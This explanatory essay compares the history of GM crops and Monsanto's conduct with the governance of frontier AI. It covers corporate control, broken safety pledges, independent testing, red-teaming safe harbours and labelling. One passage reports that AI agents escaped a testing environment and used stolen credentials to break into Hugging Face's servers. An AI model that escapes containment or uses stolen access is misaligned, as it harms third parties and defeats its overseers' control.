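In March 1998 the USDA and Delta & Pine Land, America's largest cottonseed company, received a joint patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. *The Pharmageddon Riddle* (Specter, 2000) describes genetic switches that make a fully grown plant produce a toxic protein, which sterilises its seeds. The farmer would harvest a normal crop but could not grow another from it, so a company would no longer need to sue anyone like Bowman.

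The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a small campaign group in Canada, named the invention "the Terminator". It could have harmed the more than a billion people in poor countries who depended on saved seed. It threatened American and European farmers much less, because many of them already bought new hybrid seed every year. Sterility might even have helped the environment by preventing GM traits from spreading to other plants. But the name stuck, and Monsanto took on the blame for the technology when it offered $1.9 billion for Delta & Pine Land that May, although it did not yet own the technology.

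In June 1999 Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, urged Monsanto's board to give up sterile seed. Conway supported biotechnology, and his foundation had paid to train some 400 scientists from developing countries in its methods. But he believed that Monsanto's style had alienated millions of Europeans, according to a press account republished by IATP, a farm policy institute. His other advice, set out in *Genetically Modified Crops*, included labelling GM food and using plant variety protection instead of patents in developing countries. Plant variety protection would probably have mattered more to poor farmers, because it would have let them keep saving seed.

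Monsanto accepted the advice on sterile seed. On 4 October, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999) publicly committed the company not to commercialise it. Shapiro added that the technology was at least five years from market and might never work, so Monsanto gave up little at the time by making the promise. He also left open other ways of protecting the company's inventions, including one that would switch off the added trait but leave the seed fertile. ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) complained that Monsanto was still working on related technologies, though Shapiro had written that the company was not then investing in them.

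Monsanto dropped its bid for Delta & Pine Land at the end of 1999, after a Justice Department antitrust inquiry, but bought the company in 2007. By then it had begun to describe its pledge on Terminator seed as covering food crops, which would leave out cotton. No company has sold Terminator seed, so the pledge has held. It is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed to this, because in 2000 the countries in the UN's biodiversity convention also recommended against approving such seed, even for field trials.

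### Monsanto's British advertising campaign

In the summer of 1998, soon after the sterile-seed patent, Monsanto spent £1 million on British newspaper advertisements that presented food biotechnology as "a matter of opinions" and encouraged readers to hear all sides. According to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*, the company hoped to win over the "upper socio-economic segment" of society.

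Opposition to GM ingredients rose from 44% before the advertising campaign to 51% after it, according to The Independent's *Focus*. Opposition was already growing before the campaign. BioWorld reported that Monsanto's own polling had found 38% opposed in October 1997. Pusztai's television broadcast about GM potatoes also aired in the same summer as the campaign. The advertisements failed to stop the rise in opposition, but it is unclear from the polls whether they added to it.

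Greenpeace obtained two memos apparently written by Monsanto's pollsters. In focus groups held two years after the government's announcement about BSE, telling people that British food safety agencies had approved the seed reduced their support for it. The pollsters also interviewed managers at six food retailers, including Tesco and Marks & Spencer. The managers resented Monsanto for leaving them to win public acceptance of its products, and they were open to a moratorium to relieve the pressure on them. The supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients the following spring therefore had their own grievance against Monsanto, apart from what their customers wanted.

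Monsanto also damaged its case by exaggerating its safety testing. It had advertised that it tested its crops rigorously throughout its 20 years in biotechnology. The Advertising Standards Authority found that the company's research before 1983 had not covered effects on people or the environment, according to The Independent's *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*. The authority upheld four complaints in all. Monsanto (1999) apologised to anyone the advertisements had misled and suggested that it had paid too little attention to cultural differences between Britain and America, though these differences would not excuse a false claim about safety testing.

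That October Shapiro spoke by video link to a Greenpeace conference in London. He said people had understandably taken Monsanto's confidence in the technology for "condescension or indeed arrogance", and that the company had too often forgotten to listen. He added that the company seemed to have antagonised more people than it had persuaded, The Irish Times reported in *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*. He was less contrite with Specter that autumn, saying that the dispute was really about power and that campaigners wanted a veto over new technology.

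### Whether corporate control caused the distrust

Mohorčich concludes that people's view of food companies as secretive and aggressive slowed the adoption of GM food, and Shapiro came close to agreeing. But American farmers, who signed Monsanto's contracts and faced its lawsuits, bought more of its seed nearly every year. American shoppers ate food made from those crops, while British shoppers, who had no contracts with Monsanto, refused GM food. Corporate control alone therefore cannot explain the refusal, though it might have mattered more to people who already had other reasons for doubt.

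Monsanto's opponents had tactical reasons to focus on it. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace's campaign in Britain, told Specter that Monsanto was no worse than DuPont, but that DuPont could survive without GM crops and Monsanto probably could not. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK* that Greenpeace had never campaigned against the company and that people had simply rejected GM. A former Monsanto employee listed seven causes of the opposition in the same article, including BSE, fierce competition between newspapers and people's unfamiliarity with farming. He put the company's resemblance to a stereotype of the irresponsible American multinational last. Both men had reason to play down Monsanto's conduct, Melchett because he wanted his side's arguments to get the credit.

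### GM crops from public laboratories

If corporate control was the main problem, people should have been happier with GM crops that no large company controlled. There have been several.

In the 1990s a virus was destroying Hawaii's papaya orchards. Researchers at Cornell University, the University of Hawaii and the USDA engineered resistant trees. They needed licences from Monsanto and other patent holders, but growers received the first seed free in 1998 and adopted the trees quickly. Hawaii County exempted papaya when it banned most GM crops from open fields in 2013. The councillors may have favoured a crop that local scientists had bred for local farmers, or they may just have wanted to spare an industry that already depended on it.

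Bt brinjal, an insect-resistant aubergine, offers a closer comparison because three countries considered the same inserted gene. Mahyco, an Indian seed company partly owned by Monsanto, developed it. India's environment minister halted its release in 2010 after public hearings. Mahyco also gave the technology free to Bangladesh's state agricultural institute, which bred it into local varieties from which farmers may save seed. Bangladesh approved them in 2013, and tens of thousands of farmers were growing them within a few years. This contrast is weak evidence that public ownership helps, because India's halt also stopped varieties from its own public universities, and a public university in the Philippines had no more success with the same gene.

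The Philippine case also involved Golden Rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, university scientists in Switzerland and Germany, reported in 2000 that they had added genes to rice so that it produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Specter cites a UNICEF figure of more than a hundred million children lacking the vitamin. Companies that held the relevant patents agreed to let poor farmers grow the rice without paying royalties. Golden Rice avoided two of the main complaints about the first GM crops, since farmers could save the seed and the people who ate the rice stood to benefit.

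In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. Greenpeace, MASIPAG (a network of farmers and scientists) and others went to court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and Bt aubergine, as Pulta (2024) reported in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. The judges relied on the precautionary principle and the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, and told the government to strengthen its risk assessment and monitoring. The court modified its ruling that August, and PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.

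Philippine regulators approved another publicly bred GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, in April 2026. MASIPAG opposed that too, citing weak safeguards and threats to health, crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, 2026). Public breeding has not satisfied organised opponents, but the court case doesn't show what other Filipinos think.

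Companies can still be involved when a crop is publicly owned. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event on crop biotechnology that ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry association, organised for Philippine judges this autumn. Members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals took part. Bayer helped run a similar workshop in 2025. A Filipino farmer who hears about this could reasonably doubt that the courts will be impartial, even in cases about rice that no company owns.

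Corporate control seems to have given opponents of GM crops a good argument and an obvious target, but they would have opposed the crops without it. The farmers' complaints about prices and saved seed are equally strong whether or not European shoppers trusted Monsanto.

### Power over frontier AI

A few companies also dominate frontier AI. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold more than 60% of the world's cloud computing, and each owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic. These figures resemble those for maize seed, but the lead in AI changes hands faster. By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years.

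AI companies control their products mostly through contracts and by keeping the models on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing one, much as Monsanto forbade farmers to save seed from one crop to plant the next. AI companies can also withdraw a model, which Monsanto could not do with seed already in the ground. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a company that makes coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf's customers had no say in this and had to find another way to use those models or switch to different ones.

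People may also feel that they cannot refuse AI. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student who thinks she has to learn to use it to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with her ethics. European shoppers could leave GM food on the shelf, but Americans who dislike AI have found it easier to block data centres than to avoid the technology. Local opponents and others stopped or delayed 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. Monsanto's experience suggests that advertising will do little for a company whose critics object to its power, although Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation, told Axios that the first AI company to master communication would win.

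### Promises and political money

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies voluntarily committed to the White House that they would, among other things, have outsiders test their models before release and protect the models from theft. More companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average, the companies met only about half of the criteria. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders have no way to know.

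Other promises were more specific. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received that share. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote a policy under which it had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that a pause would achieve little while its rivals carried on. That may be right, but the promise was supposed to hold despite competition, and Anthropic, like Monsanto with its promise about sterile seed, was free to change the wording.

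Companies' views on regulation have also shifted. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI, but in May 2025 he told it there was no need, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). By then, several technology executives had joined the government or travelled abroad with the president.

The AI industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who prefer a single federal standard to state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Seed and food companies had spent large sums opposing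 state labelling laws, but the AI industry is spending to influence which lawmakers are elected. The contest may be fairer if both sides spend than if only one does, but voters could still conclude that AI companies are choosing their own regulators.

### Whether open-weight models are like public crops

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own computers and adapt it. A hospital that does this doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the terms or withdraw the model. In this respect, an open-weight model is like the Bangladeshi aubergine, whose seed farmers may save.

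But companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and they can stop publishing them. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called open release the way forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Nobody outside the company took part in either decision. The Apertus model is a better match for Hawaii's papaya. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 and documented its training methods and data, but it is much weaker than the leading models. A university team could afford to engineer a papaya as good as any company's, but no university can pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs.

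Open release also carries a risk that saved seed mostly does not, because users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. It gives the hospital more independence but reduces control over everyone else who downloads the same model.

### Antitrust, public alternatives and binding promises

Antitrust law has helped farmers only slowly. The 1999 inquiry held up Monsanto's purchase of Delta & Pine Land, but the Justice Department allowed it in 2007 once Monsanto had agreed to sell its existing American cottonseed business. Bayer's discounts for independent seed companies that license its traits used to depend on sales targets for both maize and soybean, and rewarded the companies in ways that could discourage them from licensing rivals' traits. Bayer had already dropped these terms when the department announced in May 2026 that it had promised not to bring them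 back for seven years, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Secures Seed Tying and Loyalty Program Commitments from Bayer*. Peter Carstensen, a Wisconsin law professor, told Investigate Midwest (2026) that the government was "talking the talk" on concentration but questioned what it was actually doing. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from offering cheaper computing to customers who avoid rival AI models. It would protect those customers' choices, but there is no sign that the seed cases made anyone trust GM food more.

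Public alternatives have done better where they met a need that companies had neglected, as in Hawaii and Bangladesh. For the same reason, governments could fund AI models for schools, courts or minority languages. They shouldn't expect this to win over critics of AI in general, given the continued opposition to Golden Rice.

The strongest case is for making companies' promises binding. Monsanto had publicly promised not to sue farmers whose crops accidentally picked up traces of its genes. In 2013, an American appeals court rejected organic growers' request for protection from such suits because it held that Monsanto was now bound by that promise. The ruling gave the growers a commitment the company could not change, even though they lost the case.

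California's SB 53 partly binds AI developers to their safety promises. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lawmakers could require AI developers to keep their most important safety promises unchanged for a set period, as Bayer has done with its discount terms.

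## Who may test the product and publish the results

A seed contract could also stop anyone outside the company from finding out how well the seed worked. In February 2009, 26 American insect scientists told the EPA that these contracts kept them from doing their jobs. The scientists withheld their names because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation to do any research.

Independent testing can show whether a company's claims are true, and it lets people who cannot check those claims rely on someone other than the company. The history of GM crops supports the first benefit better than the second. In each of the two most famous disputes over independent studies, the scientist was probably wrong, but the institutions that corrected him still gave people reasons to distrust them.

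### The contract on the seed bag

Every bag of GM seed on sale in the United States and Canada carried a tag with the terms of an agreement that the buyer had to sign. One term prohibited using the seed for research. *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010) explains that scientists at public universities had always been able to buy any seed, pesticide or machine on the market, test it and tell farmers what they found. With GM seed, they needed each company's permission, and the negotiations were slow and expensive.

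A company could also withdraw permission after agreeing to a study. In 2007, Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota had permission from three companies to compare how well their insect-resistant maize withstood rootworms, which eat maize roots. Syngenta withdrew in 2008 and the study had to stop, as Pollack (2009) reported in *Crop scientists say biotechnology seed companies are thwarting research*. Syngenta's contract barred buyers from comparing its seed with a rival's. In North Dakota, Mark Boetel wanted to test an insecticide on GM sugar beet before farmers first planted the crop, but his university could not agree with the companies on publication rights. Chris DiFonzo, who surveyed insects in Michigan, stayed out of GM fields because her presence would have put the farmer in breach of contract.

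Sappington and colleagues listed other questions that companies' control made hard to study. These included how much Bt toxin each part of a plant contains as it ages, whether the toxin affects harmless insects or life in streams, and whether new pests move into GM fields. Elson Shields, a Cornell entomologist, complained that companies judged requests by how "friendly" or "hostile" they thought a scientist was. Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* added that companies had sometimes allowed an experiment and then blocked publication because the results were unflattering.

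The companies replied that they had to protect their patents and keep strict control of a regulated crop. But an EPA spokesman told Pollack that the government required only measures against insect resistance, and that the companies had added the other restrictions themselves.

The EPA was about to consider a request from the seed company Pioneer to shrink the refuges, the patches of ordinary maize that slow the evolution of resistance. Christian Krupke of Purdue University thought too few people had examined the drawbacks, since outside scientists could not study Pioneer's plan. But if scientists signed a research agreement with a company, the EPA could bar them from its advisory panels for having ties to industry.

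None of this shows that the companies were hiding a danger, and Sappington and colleagues defended the quality of the research that scientists had managed to publish. They worried that if a company could block studies, people would doubt every study of its crops, including the favourable ones, whether or not the company used that power. Scientists also need to be free to collect insects from GM fields to discover whether pests there have evolved resistance. In 2011, Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that rootworms in some Iowa fields had evolved resistance to a Bt toxin.

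### What the companies conceded

The press coverage surprised the industry. In June 2009 ASTA, the seed trade association, brought companies and scientists together in Iowa, and that September it approved research principles. Under these principles, a company would sign a blanket licence with a university, whose scientists could then run most studies without asking permission each time. They could compare yields across brands, feed the crop to animals, and study its effects on pests and the environment.

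The principles did not cover breeding from the seed, analysing or altering the patented genes, or developing new ways to detect them. The omission of detection methods matters most for oversight, because outsiders need their own tests to find out where a trait has spread. Seed bags also still carried the research ban, so the principles did not help scientists whose universities had no licence. And as Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety pointed out in Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010), the agreement applied only to crops already on sale, which are hard to get withdrawn.

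Antitrust law prevented ASTA from imposing the principles on its members, so a single company could stay out and make it impossible to compare all the brands. The companies also disagreed about what they had promised. Two said the wording allowed scientists to breed resistant insects in the laboratory, which helps them predict how resistance will spread, while two others thought it did not.

Welsh, Glenna and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts*, later surveyed members of two regional groups of entomologists. They found that scientists still faced limits on their research and that the public was probably losing knowledge about the crops as a result. Scientists who had faced restrictions may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not ask whether farmers or shoppers trusted the research. Still, the findings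 suggest that a voluntary agreement solved only part of the problem.

### Arpad Pusztai's potatoes

Arpad Pusztai worked at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen on a project funded by the Scottish Office, a government department. He wrote in *Memorandum submitted by Dr Arpad Pusztai* (1999) that his most important task was to devise new safety tests that regulators could use for GM food. He fed some rats potatoes carrying a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein toxic to some insects. Other rats ate ordinary potatoes, with or without the lectin mixed in. If only the rats on GM potatoes changed, the lectin could not be the cause, and suspicion would fall on the genetic engineering itself.

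Pusztai thought he had seen this result. On 10 August 1998, before publishing anything, he said on British television that it was "very, very unfair to use our fellow citizens as guinea pigs" (Rowell 2023, *Reflections on the Pusztai Affair*).

All six reviewers in the Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) found the work flawed. The GM potatoes contained almost 20% less protein than the ordinary ones, so the rats that ate them in the long trial also received a protein supplement. Either difference could have affected the rats' organs. The groups of rats were small, and the researchers made so many comparisons that some were likely to look significant by chance. They also seem to have known which diet each rat had eaten when they took the measurements. A British government advisory committee on toxicity, COT (1999), agreed that these studies alone could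 not establish what the potatoes did to rats.

Ewen and Pusztai (1999), in *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin*, made a narrower claim in The Lancet that October. They reported changes in the gut lining and said that the genetic engineering "could also have contributed" to some of them. Five of the journal's six reviewers favoured publication. Horton (2000), in *Genetically modified food*, asked how The Lancet, which he edited, and the Royal Society could have reached opposite conclusions about the same work. The two groups may have disagreed less than this suggests, because one of the five reviewers thought the paper was flawed but favoured publishing it to let other scientists see the data and to avoid suspicions of a conspiracy against Pusztai.

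The critics were right that the experiments did not show GM potatoes to be harmful, but the institute handled the matter badly. Its director backed Pusztai's comments, then suspended him within days, according to Times Higher Education's *Commons to investigate* (1999). The institute took his data, barred him from speaking publicly and did not renew his contract. A minister told Parliament that Pusztai needed the director's approval to disclose his data even after leaving the institute, although he could do similar research elsewhere (Hansard, 1999). The director denied that politicians or companies had pressured him, Times Higher Education reported.

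The institute also wrongly told the press that the potatoes carried a different lectin, one from jack beans that is poisonous to mammals. A cabinet minister and the government's chief scientific adviser then dismissed the results as the expected effect of adding a known poison, and the scientist best placed to correct them was under orders not to speak.

In February 1999, 22 scientists brought together by Friends of the Earth publicly supported Pusztai. The next month, Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's promised to drop GM ingredients. The effect of the suspension cannot be separated from that of the original broadcast or the campaign already under way. But the suspension gave people a grievance that a better rat study could not resolve, because even someone who thought the potatoes were harmless could object to how the institute had treated Pusztai. The institute could have corrected a premature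 claim by releasing the data alongside its criticisms. The Royal Society itself recommended that future GM safety studies be peer reviewed and then published.

### Gilles-Éric Séralini's rats

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French molecular biologist, and his colleagues published a two-year study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They used Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant maize NK603, a type of crop that regulators had already cleared. They divided 200 rats into single-sex groups of ten. Some groups ate different amounts of the maize, either sprayed with Roundup in the field or left unsprayed, and others drank water containing Roundup. One control group of each sex ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. The researchers reported that the treated rats developed more tumours and mostly died sooner.

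With only ten rats in each control group, a few chance deaths could produce a large difference. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex in every group. The rats were Sprague-Dawley, a breed that develops many tumours in old age whatever it eats. If the maize or the weedkiller had caused the harm, it would usually have risen steadily with the dose, but it did not. EFSA and several national agencies concluded that the study could not support its claims.

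Séralini replied that Monsanto had used the same breed in its own 90-day study, and that he had designed a general toxicity study and found the tumours unexpectedly. Monsanto's evidence did have a weakness, since a 90-day study can't detect effects that take two years to appear, but that doesn't make Séralini's result reliable.

Séralini's team had also given journalists early access to the paper only if they agreed not to show it to other scientists, so the first stories appeared with photographs of rats with large tumours but no independent criticism. Kenya banned GM food imports that November, citing the study, and kept the ban for almost ten years.

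The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. The journal's editor, A. Wallace Hayes, had examined the raw data and found no fraud, but called the results inconclusive. This was an unusual reason, because journals normally retract papers for misconduct or serious error. Earlier that year the journal had appointed a former Monsanto scientist as an associate editor, and critics suspected the company's influence. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Hayes had also had a contract with Monsanto. Hayes said he was not under contract at the time of the retraction and that the company had played no part in it. Another journal republished the study in 2014 without a new review of its science.

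The retraction therefore let critics of the study say that the journal had withdrawn it, and let supporters say that the journal's reason might apply to many other papers. It would have been better to leave the paper in place beside the criticisms and pay for a larger experiment. The EU did fund one, which tested the same maize on more rats for up to two years. Its researchers invited comments on their plans, published their data and found no harm. That gave people a much better reason to believe the maize was safe than the retraction had, though there is little sign that it changed committed opponents' minds.

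### Glyphosate and the EU's remedy

The dispute over whether glyphosate causes cancer drew public attention to studies that only companies and regulators could read. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed glyphosate alone, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency also considered the mixtures that farmers spray. The cancer agency relied on published research, but EFSA also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. Anyone who wanted to know why the two bodies disagreed would have needed the manufacturers' data.

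More than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and to have public authorities, rather than companies, commission the studies that regulators use. Its organisers submitted it in October 2017. The European Commission rejected the ban but promised more openness. In March 2019 an EU court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to refuse access to unpublished glyphosate studies. The European Parliament and Council adopted the new law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), that June, and it took effect in March 2021.

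A company that wants to sell a GM crop, pesticide or food additive must now register each supporting study with EFSA when it commissions the work. Otherwise it could run a study five times and submit only the most favourable result. If it leaves out a registered study, or relies on an unregistered one, without a good reason, its application is invalid.

EFSA also publishes the studies and data behind each application. Food Safety News' *EU rules on risk assessment come into force; reviews continue* (2021) explained that a company can ask to keep some material secret if it can show that disclosure would harm its business. EFSA must ask the public whether other relevant evidence exists. In exceptional disputes, the Commission can have EFSA order its own study to check a company's results.

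Companies still pay for and run most of the studies, which was one of the petitioners' main complaints. In *New Regulation (EU) 2019/1381*, Silano and Silano name EFSA's dependence on these studies as a source of citizens' negative views of the agency. Critics can now reanalyse a company's figures, but they cannot make the company investigate a different question.

There is little evidence on whether the law has raised trust. Stella Kyriakides, then the EU's health commissioner, said that it would, according to Food Safety Magazine. In a public consultation before the European Parliament and Council acted, respondents called access to industry studies important for trust, but people who answer such consultations care more about the subject than most. Openness did not end the glyphosate dispute either, though this was not a fair test of the law because the manufacturers had applied before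 it took effect. Governments again failed to reach a qualified majority before the Commission renewed the weedkiller's approval for ten years in November 2023.

The law is easier to justify as a way of catching errors. The 2025 retraction of an influential review from 2000, which had found glyphosate safe, illustrates the need. The journal's editor was concerned that Monsanto employees had helped write the review without saying so, and that it relied on the company's unpublished studies.

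### Access to AI models

Outsiders can test a released AI model more freely than entomologists could test GM maize in 2008. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, compare it with its rivals and publish the scores. But a safety researcher often needs to try to make the model do something harmful, and the developer's terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

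*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they work in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from closure. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Otherwise, a company could protect the researchers it likes and still threaten the others, a risk illustrated by Shields's complaint about "friendly" and "hostile" scientists.

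The US Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research. It found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. The EU went further in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

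Outside evaluators still need the developer's consent to test a model before release or to study one that a company uses only internally. METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and received information that outsiders rarely get. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this condition, which helps readers judge the report. But the condition resembles the seed companies' demand to review findings before publication, and readers have to trust that OpenAI's review did not change the report.

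### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI this autumn shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such arrangements. In July the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated and published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

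*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside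 safety monitors.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to help METR, and the rule may have been reasonable or too strict for work that required sharing information. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to judge. As in Pusztai's case, the employer controlled the evidence that would have shown whether it had acted fairly. But Pusztai announced unfinished results on television, while the OpenAI dispute concerns communication with an evaluator that the company had invited.

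OpenAI could let an independent investigator see the evidence and publish a conclusion without the confidential details. Until that happens, employees at any developer who work with outside evaluators have reason to be cautious, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

### Security, and the rules that carry over

AI developers have better reasons to restrict access than seed companies had. A thief who copies a model's weights could remove its safeguards, as users of open-weight models already can. To measure how much a model could help a criminal, an evaluator may need a version without safeguards, which a criminal would also want. Publishing a full account of how a model helped design a dangerous virus could help someone make one. The tests can also cause damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

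These dangers justify limits on particular material, but not a ban on comparing a public chatbot with its rivals or a company's veto over an evaluator's conclusions. The seed companies also said regulation required their restrictions, and the EPA's reply showed why outsiders should check such a claim.

Researchers should therefore be able to test any AI model on public sale and publish the results without permission, as entomologists could with seed before GM varieties. If they find a dangerous flaw, they should give the developer time to fix it before publishing. For unreleased models and versions without safeguards, the blanket research licence is a better starting point. A developer would give approved institutions standing access, perhaps on the developer's own secure computers, instead of negotiating every project. The law should require this of all leading developers, because the seed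 agreement let each company decide how much research to allow.

The EU's confidentiality rule can also be applied to AI. A developer could withhold a detail from the public if it justified the secrecy to a regulator, which would still see the full result. Advance registration would be harder to copy. A GM feeding study takes months, but a developer may run thousands of automated tests on a model in a day, and registering each one would bury the important results. A developer would need to register only the tests it intends to rely on in deciding whether a model is safe to release, and it would have to report the results of all of them, including the ones the model fails.

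## Labels on GM food and on AI-generated content

Few shoppers will read a published feeding study, but most can read a short label. In polls, about nine in ten Americans wanted GM food to be labeled. Food companies spent tens of millions of dollars to keep labels off because they expected shoppers to take them as a warning. Some researchers instead expected people to worry less once they could see which foods were GM and avoid them if they chose.

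Vermont's 2016 requirement to label GM food tested both predictions. Sales of labelled food did not collapse, and the evidence that labels reassured anyone is weak. The public argument over labelling seems to have affected purchases more than the labels did. The EU now requires labels on some AI-generated content, and experiments on those labels have produced similarly mixed results.

### The votes in California and Washington

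California's Proposition 37, on the ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on GM food and banned companies from marketing it as "natural". Support began at more than two to one, according to Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012). Opponents then spent $45.6 million and supporters $8.9 million. Monsanto gave opponents $8.1 million. The measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%, according to UC Law SF's *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012).

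Supporters of the measure accused opponents of lying. In Scientific American's *Fight to Know*, the public health lawyer Michele Simon complained that opponents had claimed in the official state voter guide that four organisations considered GM food safe. She said one of the four was an industry front group. But Food Safety News also blamed the supporters for writing the measure badly and failing to explain it. The early polls may have overstated support anyway, since a person can favour a label when a pollster doesn't mention its cost, then vote against it after hearing that it might raise food prices.

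Washington voted on a similar measure, Initiative 522, in November 2013. Opponents spent a record $22 million and won narrowly, according to The Columbian's *Appeals court upholds $18M campaign fine*. Half of that money came from the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, which reported the contributions as its own, although the real donors included PepsiCo, Coca-Cola, Nestlé and General Mills. State Attorney General Bob Ferguson sued the association and produced internal documents showing that it had hidden the companies' names to protect them from public backlash. It had collected $14 million from its members for the purpose, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

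The association named the donors after Ferguson sued, but his office argued that the damage was already done. The state's Supreme Court found that the association had broken the law intentionally. In January 2022 the court upheld an $18 million penalty by five votes to four, and its chief justice wrote that the concealment had "struck at the core of open and transparent elections", according to a news report republished by Washington Courts. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced that the association, by then renamed the Consumer Brands Association, had agreed to pay $9 million and apologise. A third of the money went to groups that feed people in need.

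The scandal gave Washingtonians a reason to distrust food companies that was unrelated to genetics. The companies had asked voters to accept that shoppers did not need to know what was in their food, while concealing who was paying to make that argument. No survey shows whether Washingtonians trusted the companies less as a result.

Oregon's labelling measure failed in 2014 by 837 votes out of 1.5 million, while Colorado's lost by 31 percentage points (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020, *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling*). Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same, but too few did.

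### Vermont's month of labels

Vermont's legislature passed an unconditional GM labeling law, which the governor signed in May 2014. From 1 July 2016, packaged food had to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering" if GM ingredients made up more than 0.9% of its weight. A manufacturer that did not comply faced a fine of $1,000 a day for each product. The law exempted restaurant meals, meat and dairy products.

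The Grocery Manufacturers Association asked a federal court to block Vermont's law and lost. In January 2016, the soup company Campbell's announced that it would label its GM products nationwide. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021), General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars and others made similar announcements that March, days after a bill to override the law failed in the Senate. Other companies stopped supplying Vermont, and one supermarket chain expected to lose at least 3,000 products.

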